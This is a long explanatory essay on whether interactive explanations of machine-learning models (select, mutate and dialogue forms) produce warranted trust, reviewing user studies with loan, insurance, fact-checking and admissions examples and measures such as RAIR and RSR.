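# Do interactive explanations of machine-learning models produce warranted trust?

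## Interactive explanations and warranted trust

Users can affect the content or form of an interactive explanation of a machine-learning model by choosing what to see, changing an input or a setting, or asking a question. A static explanation appears once and does not change. Both belong to explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make models intelligible to the people who use them or are affected by their results. Most explanations are still static, but designers have turned to interaction because people misread static explanations and because these often don't answer a particular reader's question.

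Someone who uses a model's advice needs to trust it when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Interaction might help, because a person who can probe a model has more chances to find its mistakes. It might also just make people more confident in the model and in their own understanding of it, whether or not that confidence is warranted.

### A refused loan

A machine-learning model is a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs comes from past examples instead of a programmer's instructions. Suppose a bank has trained one on the records of earlier borrowers, and Ana applies for a loan of 15,000 euros. The model's inputs, called features, are her income, her existing debts of 9,000 euros, the length of her credit history, her time in her present job and the size of the loan. Its output, or prediction, is a 62% chance that Ana will fail to repay. The bank's limit is 50%, so the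 loan officer's screen shows a recommendation to refuse the loan, but the officer makes the decision.

Feature importance gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. If the model's average output over all applicants is 40%, Ana's scores might be +18 points for her debts, +9 for her short credit history, −5 for her steady job and 0 for everything else. Added to the average, these give her 62%, though not every method produces scores that sum to the prediction. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. With debts of 6,000 euros instead of 9,000, Ana's figure would have been 48% and the recommendation would have been to lend. In a what-if query, the user picks the change. For example, the officer lowers the loan to 12,000 euros and reruns the model, which gives 55%, still a refusal.

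All of this information is about the model and doesn't settle whether Ana would repay. To catch an error, the officer has to compare the explanation with something he knows that is missing from the model's data. If a letter in the file shows that Ana paid off most of her debts last month, a score of 18 points for debts is a warning, and he has a good reason to override the recommendation. If there is no letter, the same score looks like a sensible justification, because debts should generally count against a borrower.

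### Select, mutate and dialogue

Ana's importance scores and the counterfactual about her debts are a static explanation when printed on paper. The same content can become interactive in several ways.

In the select form, the user chooses which part or kind of explanation to see, without changing the explanation itself. The officer might use a dashboard with menus or tabs for different explanations. He looks at the importance scores, skips the counterfactual, and hides every feature that scored below 6 points.

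In the mutate form, the user changes inputs or settings and sees how the prediction or explanation changes. The officer drags a slider for debts down from 9,000 euros and watches the predicted risk fall until, a little above 6,000, it drops below the bank's limit. He has found the counterfactual himself and has also seen the predictions for the debt levels in between.

In dialogue, the user and the system exchange questions and answers. The officer types a question about why Ana's debts weighed so heavily and gets the importance scores in a sentence. He asks what would have happened if her debts had been smaller and gets the counterfactual. The system can also ask him questions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment on loan approvals that used a conversational interface of this kind.

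The case for interactive explanations predates today's chatbots. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) argued that no single display suits every audience, since someone whose mortgage application has failed has different concerns from a data scientist debugging the same system. It proposed that a system should give an initial explanation, then let users ask follow-up questions and examine the details. It illustrated this with a typed conversation about a model that classifies pictures as dogs or fish, but added that a graphical interface would probably work better than text.

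The forms overlap, since a chatbot that runs what-if queries on request is both dialogue and mutate. They also differ in how much a user can learn, which complicates every comparison with a static sheet. The sheet shows one counterfactual, while the slider lets the officer produce hundreds of predictions. If slider users then do better on a test, the extra facts, rather than the interaction, may be the whole reason. An equal-information design removes that doubt by letting the compared groups learn the same facts, so that only the interaction differs. But it also removes much of the slider's benefit, which is that users can explore more predictions.

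### Forty-eight user studies

The division into these forms comes from *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (2023), a scoping review, which maps what a field has studied. Bertrand, Viard and colleagues reviewed 48 empirical studies in which users evaluated interactive explanations, and grouped the techniques by their role in the cognitive process of explaining. They found that interactive explanations improved perceived usefulness and the performance of the human and AI working together, but took users longer. The studies gave conflicting results on cognitive load (the mental effort a task demands) and overconfidence.

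Better team performance does not establish that trust is warranted, because it does not show how the improvement came about. When the AI is more accurate than the person, anything that makes the person follow it more often, including blind faith, raises the team's score. The longer times are just as ambiguous, since a user may spend the extra minutes on scrutiny or on fiddling with the controls.

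In an early experiment in the workshop proceedings *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), giving operators control over which information they accessed, an instance of select, raised their trust in the system but did not clearly improve their performance. Operators with this control rated their trust at 4.04, against 3.66 for those without it (p = 0.01). They were also quicker, contrary to the general pattern. Their performance was 55.00% against 50.56%, which the researchers called an improvement, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). The trust ratings do not show whether the operators had any better reason to trust the system.

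Part of the conflict over cognitive load seems to come from differences between forms of interaction. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) showed participants explanations of a computer-vision model (a model that classifies images) in four types of presentation. Twelve participants said that filtering, a form of selecting that let them control how much was visible, made the explanations less overwhelming. Twelve found the counterfactuals, a form of mutating, overwhelming. The counterfactuals offered 64 possible edited images, and each edit also changed the explanation. Participants still used the edits to clear up confusion from the static versions and to check their understanding. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants with interactive counterfactuals also reported substantially higher trust and understanding than those with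 static explanations, though the interactivity sometimes added to cognitive load.

Dialogue can lower trust. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants who received reflective questions generated by the AI before deciding scored lower on trust and comfort than those given plain text explanations (p = 0.024). The researchers suspect that the questions added mental work and made people more critical of the AI's suggestions, but the study's ratings of consistency and cognitive load did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.263).

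Overconfidence does not depend simply on whether an explanation is interactive. People who can handle a model's controls may overestimate how well they understand it, an error known as the illusion of explanatory depth, but probing the model can also lower their confidence. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested ASQ-IT, a tool for examining agents that have learned their behaviour by trial and error. The user describes a situation and the tool retrieves video clips in which it occurs. Users tried to work out which event triggered a change in a driving agent's behaviour. Six of the eight adjusted their confidence in a way that the researchers judged justifiable, four of them downwards. The sample is too small to generalise from, but it shows that interaction does not always inflate confidence.

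Rising confidence can also be warranted. In the user study for *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (2020), participants judged whether a model's prediction about a patient was accurate, and judged again as they saw further explanations of the same case. Both their accuracy and their confidence rose. Because the study compared earlier answers with later ones, the gain may come simply from seeing more explanations. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) points out that free exploration of a model gives users richer information but does not ensure that they understand it.

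### What makes trust warranted

A trust rating of 4.04 might reflect good judgement or a pleasant interface. To tell which, we need to know what caused the trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) bases its definition on such causes.

They start from a contract, meaning a particular thing the model should do, such as predict repayment correctly or treat applicants of different races alike. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can maintain that contract. A person trusts the model if she perceives it as trustworthy in that respect and accepts vulnerability to its actions. Trust therefore requires risk. The loan officer risks a default and Ana risks losing a loan she deserves, so both are in a position to trust the model. On this account, a participant who rates her trust in a model on a trivial task, with nothing at stake,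 has reported neither trust nor trustworthiness.

Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. For Jacovi and colleagues, this means it must be possible, at least in theory, to change the person's trust by manipulating the model's capability. Trust with any other cause is unwarranted. Their example of such a cause is a high-quality interface. Projects with large budgets tend to have both accurate models and polished interfaces, but the polish does not make the model accurate. If the officer trusts the system because the sliders are smooth, someone could quietly degrade the model without changing his trust.

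By this definition, the officer's trust in an excellent model can be unwarranted. If the sliders caused his trust, it does him no harm while the model stays excellent, and counting his mistakes would not reveal that it is unwarranted. The harm comes when the bank puts a poorer model behind the same screen. Distrust is likewise warranted when the model's incapacity causes it. An explanation therefore succeeds when it makes people doubt a bad model, so the low trust ratings for reflective questions in *Engaging with AI* could be a success or a failure, depending on how good the AI's suggestions were.

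Explanations can produce warranted trust even when a model performs badly overall. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is no more accurate than a coin toss but is correct more often for some groups of applicants than for others. Once an explanation reveals this pattern, a user can anticipate which predictions will be correct, even though the model's accuracy has not changed. For Jacovi and colleagues, trusting a model's correctness means having access to the pattern that distinguishes its correct predictions from its incorrect ones.

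The definition implies a test in which the researcher measures users' trust, changes the model's real quality, and measures trust again. Jacovi and colleagues suggest handicapping the model, improving its predictions, or replacing it with an oracle that is always right. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. To find out whether interaction helps, the researcher would run the test once with the static sheet and once with the slider, and compare how closely trust followed the model's quality.

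That experiment is hard to run because it needs at least two models, and crossing them with two kinds of explanation requires four groups of participants instead of the usual two. A degraded model also produces different explanations, so it is difficult to change the model's quality without changing what participants see on the screen. Jacovi and colleagues described this area as underdeveloped. Most experimenters instead keep one model, select cases so that some of its advice is wrong, and compare what people do when the advice is right with what they do when it is wrong. Each wrong case stands in for a small drop in the model's quality. If people behave the same way in both cases, the correctness of the advice cannot be influencing them.

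### From trust to reliance

The substitute measures reliance, which is different from trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that an observer can record. A bank customer may distrust her adviser but follow his advice because she thinks it is her best option, or trust him in general but reject one recommendation. Overtrust is therefore believing a model is more reliable than it is, while overreliance is following its advice when it is wrong.

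*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports only a loose connection between participants' stated reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations (r = .425). Stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in what people did. Higher trust on a questionnaire after an interactive explanation is therefore some evidence that people will follow the model more, but it doesn't show whether they will follow it in the right cases.

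Simple counts of behaviour have the same gap. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that aimed to measure appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Eight of them reported the agreement fraction, the share of decisions in which the user ends up with the AI's answer. Whether a high agreement fraction is good depends on the quality of the model. The most common measure, used in 16 studies, was the accuracy of the final decisions, which can also mislead, though less obviously.

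Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use a small example to show that how often people follow an AI does not by itself determine how accurate their decisions are. An AI gives ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them correct. A person who follows all ten gets 70% right, and a person who overrides all ten gets 30%. Someone who follows seven of the ten could score anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven. Accuracy can also improve just because people follow the AI more often, even if they get no better at spotting its errors. Two interventions may therefore look equally effective when judged by accuracy, even though one has made people more compliant and the other has made them more critical.

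### Two fractions

To see whether advice improved or worsened a decision, the experimenter has to know what the person would have decided alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore use a procedure from research on human advisers, in which the participant decides, receives the advice, and then decides again. They discard the cases in which the first decision matches the advice, because if the final decision matches too, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. When the only options are to lend or refuse, exactly one of the first decision and the advice is correct in each remaining case.

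From these disagreements they compute two fractions, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the names relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) and relative positive self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = cases in which the user was first wrong, the AI was right, and the user switched to the AI's answer ÷ all cases in which the user was first wrong and the AI was right

RSR = cases in which the user was first right, the AI was wrong, and the user kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the user was first right and the AI was wrong

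RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1. A high RAIR means that the user usually accepts the AI's correct advice when her own first answer was wrong, and a high RSR means that she usually keeps her correct answer when the AI's advice is wrong. One minus RSR measures overreliance, but only in cases where the user was right before she saw the AI's advice.

Suppose the loan officer and the model disagree about 30 applicants. The model is right about 20 of them, and the officer is right about the other 10. The table compares the officer's final decisions with and without an explanation.

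| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (20 cases): officer switches to the AI's answer | 7 | 12 |
| RAIR | 7/20 = 0.35 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| AI wrong (10 cases): officer keeps his right answer | 6 | 2 |
| RSR | 6/10 = 0.60 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Final decisions that agree with the AI | 7 + 4 = 11 | 12 + 8 = 20 |
| Correct final decisions | 7 + 6 = 13 | 12 + 2 = 14 |

Agreement with the AI nearly doubles, from 11 cases to 20, while the number of correct decisions rises only from 13 to 14. The result would look like a large success if evaluated by agreement or by a question about trust, but like a slight improvement if evaluated by accuracy. The fractions show that the officer gained five correct decisions by accepting good advice and lost four by accepting bad advice.

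Even the slight improvement in the officer's score overstates the explanation's benefit. With the explanation, he follows 60% of the model's right advice and 80% of its wrong advice. If he had followed the model in 20 of the 30 cases picked at random, he would on average have made between 16 and 17 correct decisions, more than the 14 he managed. His score rose only because the model is right in two thirds of their disagreements, so following it more often helps even when he picks the cases badly. The sum of RAIR and RSR can reveal this problem. A person who follows the AI with a fixed probability p, whatever the case, will on average have a RAIR of p and an RSR of 1 − p, which sum to 1. A sum above 1 means the person follows right advice more often than wrong advice. The officer's sum is 0.95 without the explanation and 0.80 with it.

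RAIR and RSR have also moved in opposite directions in real experiments. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples gave a RAIR between 0.3% and 32.9% higher than explanations based on features alone, and an RSR between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than no explanation at all. The baselines differ and both intervals come close to zero, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain, but their directions match the table. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues with 200 participants, explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR, according to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023).

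A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), used other measures and reached a similar conclusion. Adding natural-language explanations to the AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference consistent with chance (p = .515). The effect of explanations on adherence did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against interpreting the overall gain as a better ability to distinguish the two.

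Earlier results with feature importance, the most familiar kind of explanation, were no more consistent. Schemmer and colleagues tabulated five experiments that showed people feature-importance scores for the case they were judging. Appropriate reliance improved in two, got worse in two and stayed the same in one. Because static explanations can make reliance less appropriate, an interactive explanation that outperforms a static one may still be no better than advice with no explanation.

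Schoeffer and colleagues point out that the two-decision procedure differs from many real settings, where nobody makes an independent judgement before the AI's advice appears, and that people who have committed to an answer may anchor on it. The bank officer would normally see Ana's application and the model's recommendation on the same screen. If recording a first answer makes people reluctant to switch, laboratory values of RAIR will be too low for his situation and values of RSR too high. He will then accept bad advice more readily than the experiments suggest.

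## Choosing what to see in an insurance quote

A customer asking why her car insurance costs so much may care only about the parts of the price she can change. The select form lets her look at those and skip the rest. *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this kind of choice helps lay users understand a price or only makes them happier with the explanation.

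### Cards, buttons and example prices

Participants advised Marianne, a fictional 43-year-old who wanted to insure a car that she and her 21-year-old daughter drove. A model had calculated her price from the likely number of claims and their likely cost. The explanation was a set of cards, one for each feature. Each card showed Marianne's value for that feature and its effect on her price, with reductions in green and increases in red. The effects came from SHAP, a common feature-importance method. As in Ana's case, the scores and the average prediction add up to the model's prediction.

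Bove and colleagues built four versions of the page. The plainest had only the cards. The exploration version added buttons that sorted the cards by the size of their effect, by whether the customer could change the feature, or by category. It also added a button on each card that opened a page of example prices. For the value of the car, this page had a bar chart of the prices for up to 20 other values. For the make and model, it had a drop-down list and showed which cars had the lowest price, a similar price and the highest price. In the researchers' illustration, a customer quoted 187.22 euros would pay 143.91 for a Citroën and 236.81 for a Mercedes. The context version instead added a text on how the system sets prices, an actuary's note on why each feature matters, and a card stating that the model does not use the customer's gender. The last version combined exploration and context.

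The exploration version mostly counts as "select", because users chose from prepared material and couldn't enter their own values. Looking up the price for another car is close to a what-if query, though.

The researchers recruited 91 volunteers aged 18 to 35 and ran the study in a laboratory with a moderator present. They excluded two people who reported knowing too much about AI or insurance, and nine who answered the questions without interacting with the page. That left 80 participants, about 20 for each version. To measure objective understanding, the researchers gave them 22 statements to mark as true, false or "I don't know" while the page was still open. Each statement concerned whether a feature affected Marianne's price, the direction of the effect, or whether the effect would probably differ for another person. Participants then answered eight questions about their satisfaction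 with the explanation, each on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Version of the page | Correct answers (of 22) | Satisfaction (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Cards only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| Cards with exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| Cards with context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| Cards with exploration and context | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Satisfaction averaged 4.53 in the two versions with exploration and 4.11 in the two without it (p = .03). The paper gives the test statistic as 1.90 in the text and 2.15 in a table, but only 2.15 fits the reported p-value and averages. Objective understanding did not improve. People with exploration averaged 14.68 right answers out of 22 and people without it 15.13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the spread of the scores suggests that a true gain of more than one answer is unlikely. Neither group did especially well, since random guessing would average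 11.

Context had a larger effect than exploration, even though it required no interaction. It raised satisfaction from 3.96 to 4.68 (p = .0003). Correct answers also rose, from 14.34 to 15.49, but this increase fell just short of significance (p = .06). For an insurer that wants its customers to understand their prices, a few paragraphs by an actuary seem more useful than sorting buttons.

*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) accurately summarises the experiment as finding higher satisfaction without better objective understanding. But it also describes the interaction as limited to sorting and displaying the relevant features, which leaves out the example prices. Those prices gave the exploration groups facts that the other groups could not get, such as how much more a Mercedes would cost, so the groups did not have equal information.

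Interaction usually looks better than it is when the people who explore also get more information. Here they got extra facts and still scored no higher, which seems to count more heavily against exploration. However, the test covered little of what the example prices taught. Knowing the price for a Mercedes doesn't help anyone say whether the car's value raised or lowered Marianne's own price, because the card already shows that. It might help with the statements about other people, but the researchers do not report scores for each kind of statement. Exploration may therefore have taught participants something that the 22 statements did not test.

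Bove and colleagues suggest that satisfaction rose partly because many people regard insurance as opaque. Customers with low expectations might trust any insurer more if it exposes its model. Such trust would be unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because openness would produce it even if the prices were badly wrong. The experiment can't confirm this, since it didn't measure trust and all participants saw prices from the same model. As with the operators who could choose their information, participants' opinions improved without a clear gain in their measured results.

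The reported gain in satisfaction was measured only among people who used the page. Nine volunteers, a tenth of the total, were excluded because they ignored it, even in a supervised laboratory. Real customers with nobody watching would probably ignore it more often.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Users who like an explanation without understanding the model any better may be under the illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named and measured in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their procedure:

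1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these things work, with each step causing the next.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
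5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

Participants rated their understanding lower after they tried to explain. Someone might give herself a 5 for zippers, then lower her rating when she finds that she cannot say how the slider makes the teeth lock. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, procedures or stories. People can easily check whether they know the capital of a country, but it is much harder to say what a complete explanation of a zipper would contain.

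Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, argued that feature-importance explanations could produce the same illusion, citing two causes that Rozenblit and Keil had proposed. First, people who can name the parts of a system tend to assume they know how the parts work together. A list of features with scores shows the parts but hides interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Second, people overestimate how accurately they will remember what they have seen. A user might look at a few applicants, turn what she remembers into a general rule, and not notice that the rule fails for others. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes a related confusion between knowing how to operate a device and knowing how it works, which would matter for any explanation with controls.

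### Self-ratings before and after a test

To test their argument, Chromik and colleagues asked people to imagine they were private lenders on a website that matches lenders with borrowers. A random forest, a model that combined the votes of 100 simple decision procedures, predicted each borrower's risk of default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests in which a cell's colour showed whether its value raised or lowered the predicted risk, and by how much. The average risk was 32%, and in one request, having three or more dependants took 7 percentage points off it.

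This interface offered more choice than the insurance page. Users could sort the table by any column, point at a cell to see its exact score, and call up a different set of 16 requests. These functions all belong to select. Users could also make up a loan request and see the model's prediction for it, a what-if query, which belongs to mutate. Every participant had all of these functions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of choosing from the effect of the explanations.

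Forty people took part under supervision by video call, and another 107, all with university degrees, took part online on their own. The online group began with up to five minutes of predictions without explanations. Both groups then had up to ten minutes to explore the explanations and wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model behaves. Next, they answered eight test questions. In six, they gave the prediction they expected from the model for a given request, and in two, they chose which of three requests the model rated most or least risky. Finally, they saw their own answers beside the model's and how many matched. Participants rated their understanding on a 7-point scale after each stage.

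| When participants rated their understanding | Online (107 people) | Supervised (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After predictions without explanations | 4.33 | no rating |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing their own explanation | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After answering the test questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations raised the online group's ratings of their own understanding, but the test results lowered them again. By the end, 72% of the online participants and 63% of the supervised ones rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring. A 4 on the scale meant understanding the relative importance of the features, and the average rating fell from slightly above 4 to slightly below it.

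Answering the questions did not lower the average rating in either group. Writing an explanation lowered supervised participants' ratings but barely changed online participants' ratings. Ratings in both groups fell when people saw how many answers they had got wrong. Online participants put in less effort, exploring for an average of 3.8 minutes compared with 9.8 for supervised participants. They were also more confident in their test answers, although they did slightly worse. Asking people to explain a model to themselves may therefore do little to correct their confidence unless they take the task seriously.

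The test scores suggest that the early ratings were too high. Participants had learned only a little about the model. Online participants answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly and supervised participants 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

Part of the final drop could be a sensible reaction to a bad mark. A harder test would presumably have produced a bigger fall, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of how strong the illusion was. The gap between 3.64 and 4.33 also doesn't establish that explanations left people feeling less knowledgeable than predictions alone, because the 4.33 rating came before any test, and a test at that stage might have lowered it too.

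Choosing what to look at sometimes worked against the illusion. Six of the supervised participants thought aloud while they explored. One sorted the table, quickly called up new sets of requests, and decided that the prediction followed credit history, but then found a request that broke his rule. Most of the six used such exceptions as starting points, often copying a request into the what-if row and changing one value at a time. Others built rules from fragments. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and missed the role of another feature. The same controls helped people find exceptions and collect anecdotes, and six people are too few to show which happens more often.

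Neither this experiment nor the insurance study measured reliance. Chromik and colleagues asked participants what the model would predict, not whether the borrower would repay, and no participant had to accept or reject a loan on the model's advice. A lender who overrates her understanding of the model could still notice when its advice conflicts with a borrower's file, while one who rates her understanding modestly could follow the model because she feels unqualified to disagree. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people's subjective ratings did not predict their performance on actual decisions. The loan dashboard study by He and colleagues is closer to what is needed, because participants had to make decisions with the dashboard.

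### Opening the evidence

Choosing what to see can affect people's decisions only if they look at what they choose. People often give little attention even to an explanation that is already on the screen. Spillner and colleagues asked people to predict which university students would drop out, first alone and then with a model's suggestion, which usually came with feature-importance scores. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who saw that case missed it. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the model's suggestion and explanation.

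The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it appeared in the easiest case, where the model agreed with everyone's first answer. Participants generally took about 46% less time over their final decision when the model agreed with them. That is efficient, but when the person and the model make the same mistake, the person has little reason to read an explanation that might reveal it. People would presumably be even less likely to read an explanation behind a button, since they would first have to decide to open it.

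*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports figures on what people choose to open. Its 208 participants assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites, for example that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a control group saw only the verdict and the percentage restated in a sentence. These explanations were static, but two documents on which the model had based its verdict stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them.

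Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier research that Warren and colleagues cite, participants clicked on at least one of an AI system's source links only 22% to 28% of the time. Much of the difference is probably because those links led to outside websites, while these documents appeared in the same window. Participants in this study were also paid and had only eight claims to assess, with up to five minutes for each.

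Written explanations made people less thorough. In the control group, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those who saw explanations of the verdict and 55% of those who saw explanations of the certainty. Many people seem to have decided that they could skip some of the documents because they had a plausible summary.

Unlike the insurance and lending studies, this one recorded what people did with wrong advice. For each claim, participants chose either to use the model's verdict or to do more research. They used correct verdicts 73.4% of the time and wrong ones 35.7% of the time. The researchers made the model's stated certainty independent of whether it was right, so participants could not have used it to tell correct verdicts from wrong ones. They must have used something else, such as the documents, the explanations or their own knowledge. However, there were only eight claims,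 so a few obvious mistakes could account for much of the gap.

Although the explanations reduced checking, reliance did not differ measurably between the groups. Participants accepted wrong verdicts in 39.5% of cases with explanations of the verdict, 32.1% with explanations of the certainty and 35.5% in the control group. One possible reason is that people skipped documents mainly when the explanation gave them enough to judge the claim. Another is that the control group opened some of the extra documents without reading them carefully.

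People who trusted the system more said they used the evidence less (r = −.29) and the explanations more (r = .26). Both correlations are weak, and they don't show that reading evidence lowers trust. For one participant, distrust came first: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Any study of explanations on demand has this problem, because the people who open them may already differ from those who don't.

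The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment, so its correlation of .425 between ratings and behaviour comes from the same 208 people and is not separate evidence. Warren and colleagues also report negative correlations within each of the three groups, from −.17 to −.35. These could combine into a positive correlation only if the groups differed widely in both trust and reliance, and they found no such differences. At least one of the reported signs is probably wrong, which makes the .425 figure less dependable.

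All three groups could open the documents, so comparing them does not show the effect of access. To test whether choosing to see evidence makes reliance more appropriate, the study would have needed two more groups, one that could not open the documents and one that saw the same documents without having to click.

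## Moving sliders in an admissions model and an abstract classifier

The mutate form gives users more to learn from than sorting a list or opening a document, but two experiments on it reached different results. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that people who could change an applicant's details understood an admissions model better than people who could only look at examples. Kölmel and colleagues found that people who could adjust how a program generated counterfactuals understood an abstract classifier no better than people without that control.

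### An admissions model with adjustable applicants

Cheng and colleagues built a model that sorted applicants for a master's programme into four groups: strong reject, weak reject, weak accept and strong accept. They made up 100 student profiles that matched a public university's aggregate statistics, and two of the researchers labelled each profile by hand. They then used the labels to train a linear model, which multiplies each attribute of an applicant by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Leaving aside a constant, the formula is:

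score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₅x₁₅

Here x₁ might be the applicant's grade average and w₁ the weight the model gives it. Three cut-offs on the score separate the four decisions.

Each interface showed an applicant's fifteen attributes on a card, together with the model's decision. In the two interactive versions, users could make what-if queries by changing the attributes and seeing the new decision. In the two static versions, they could only scroll through a fixed set of applicants. One interactive and one static version also had a bar chart showing how the weighted attributes added up to the score and where the cut-offs were. The static version without the chart contained 20 applicants, five for each decision. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

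The researchers recruited 202 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and excluded three who failed an attention check. About 70% of the remaining 199 said they knew little or nothing about algorithms. Participants could study the interface for as long as they liked. They received $2, plus up to $3 for correct answers in a quiz on the model.

Five of the twelve quiz questions asked what the model would decide about an applicant, or which of three applicants it would rate highest. Four asked which of several changes would most improve an applicant's chances. The other three concerned attributes whose names the researchers had hidden. One of these asked whether raising "Unnamed Attribute 1" from 40 to 70 would help an applicant, hurt her or make no difference. Participants could not guess the answer from general knowledge, as they could guess that better grades help.

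The averages below follow from the differences from the control group that Cheng and colleagues report.

| Version | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-reported understanding (1 to 7) | Minutes spent | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.63 | 4.70 | 4.81 | 4.46 |
| Static, no chart | 5.18 | 4.98 | 5.87 | 4.48 |
| Static, with chart | 5.97 | 5.00 | 7.52 | 4.70 |
| Interactive, no chart | 6.94 | 5.34 | 10.04 | 4.70 |
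| Interactive, with chart | 7.50 | 5.39 | 11.88 | 4.51 |

Cheng and colleagues put the benefit of interaction at 2.06 more correct answers (p < .001), but this figure is probably too high. It equals the gap between the interactive version without a chart and a baseline that pools the matching static version with the control group, who saw no explanation. Comparing each interactive version with its static counterpart gives a gain of 1.76 answers without the chart and 1.53 with it. The average gain, about 1.6 out of 12, is still substantial, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

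The static version without the chart, which showed twenty examples with their decisions, taught people little more than the control, which only listed the attribute names. The researchers write that all four interfaces beat the control, but their table shows that this one's advantage of 0.55 answers was not statistically significant.

Self-reported understanding also rose with interaction, by a published 0.51 points on the 7-point scale. The same correction reduces this gain to just under 0.4, which is borderline significant. Quiz scores rose more, by roughly 0.8 standard deviations compared with 0.3 for self-reported understanding. On these averages, the controls did not make people feel they had learned more than they had.

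Other characteristics were related to claimed understanding or to quiz scores, but not both. People who described themselves as more technically literate also claimed to understand the model better (p < .001), but did no better on the quiz. People with a bachelor's degree did better on the quiz (p < .05) without claiming to understand more. A designer who relied on self-reports would therefore have misjudged who needed help.

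Cheng and colleagues do not make clear whether participants could still use the interface during the quiz. They write that people explored it and then completed a survey, but they also describe the minutes in the table as time spent using the interface to answer quiz questions. If it stayed open, a participant with the interactive version could have entered the applicant from a question and copied the model's decision. Few people probably did this systematically, since average scores were around 7 out of 12, but even occasional copying would inflate the gain.

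### Why trust did not change

Average trust ranged from 4.46 to 4.70 across the five groups, with no significant difference between them. Participants' comments suggest that many of them objected to the use of an algorithm, regardless of its rule. One participant thought the model was reliable because it considered so many factors, but was "still uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision". Others said that an algorithm would miss exceptional cases or that they couldn't plead with it. Some distrusted the hidden attributes, which may have lowered trust in all five groups, since they all saw them.

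The flat ratings don't necessarily mean that the explanations failed. Learning how heavily the model weighs test scores doesn't tell participants whether it picks good students, so it gave them little reason to trust the model more or less. The model had learned from two researchers' opinions of made-up applicants, so there was no record of how any admitted student had fared. Participants also risked nothing, so their ratings would barely count as trust under Jacovi and colleagues' definition. Because the experiment used only one model, it couldn't show whether interactive users would have trusted a worse one less.

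### Controls reveal extra facts

The admissions study did not have an equal-information design, so its interactive users may have scored higher just because they saw more predictions. The extra predictions were also unusually informative. Suppose a user wants to know whether the quantitative test affects the model's decisions. With the static version, she needs two applicants who differ only in that score, and she will almost never find such a pair among 20 people with fifteen attributes each. With the interactive version, she can create the pair by raising one applicant's score from 150 to 165 and leaving everything else alone. Because the model is linear, this adds fifteen times the test's weight to any applicant's total, so she can learn something about all of them from one comparison. She may still wrongly conclude that the test has no effect, because the displayed decision changes only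 if the total crosses a cut-off.

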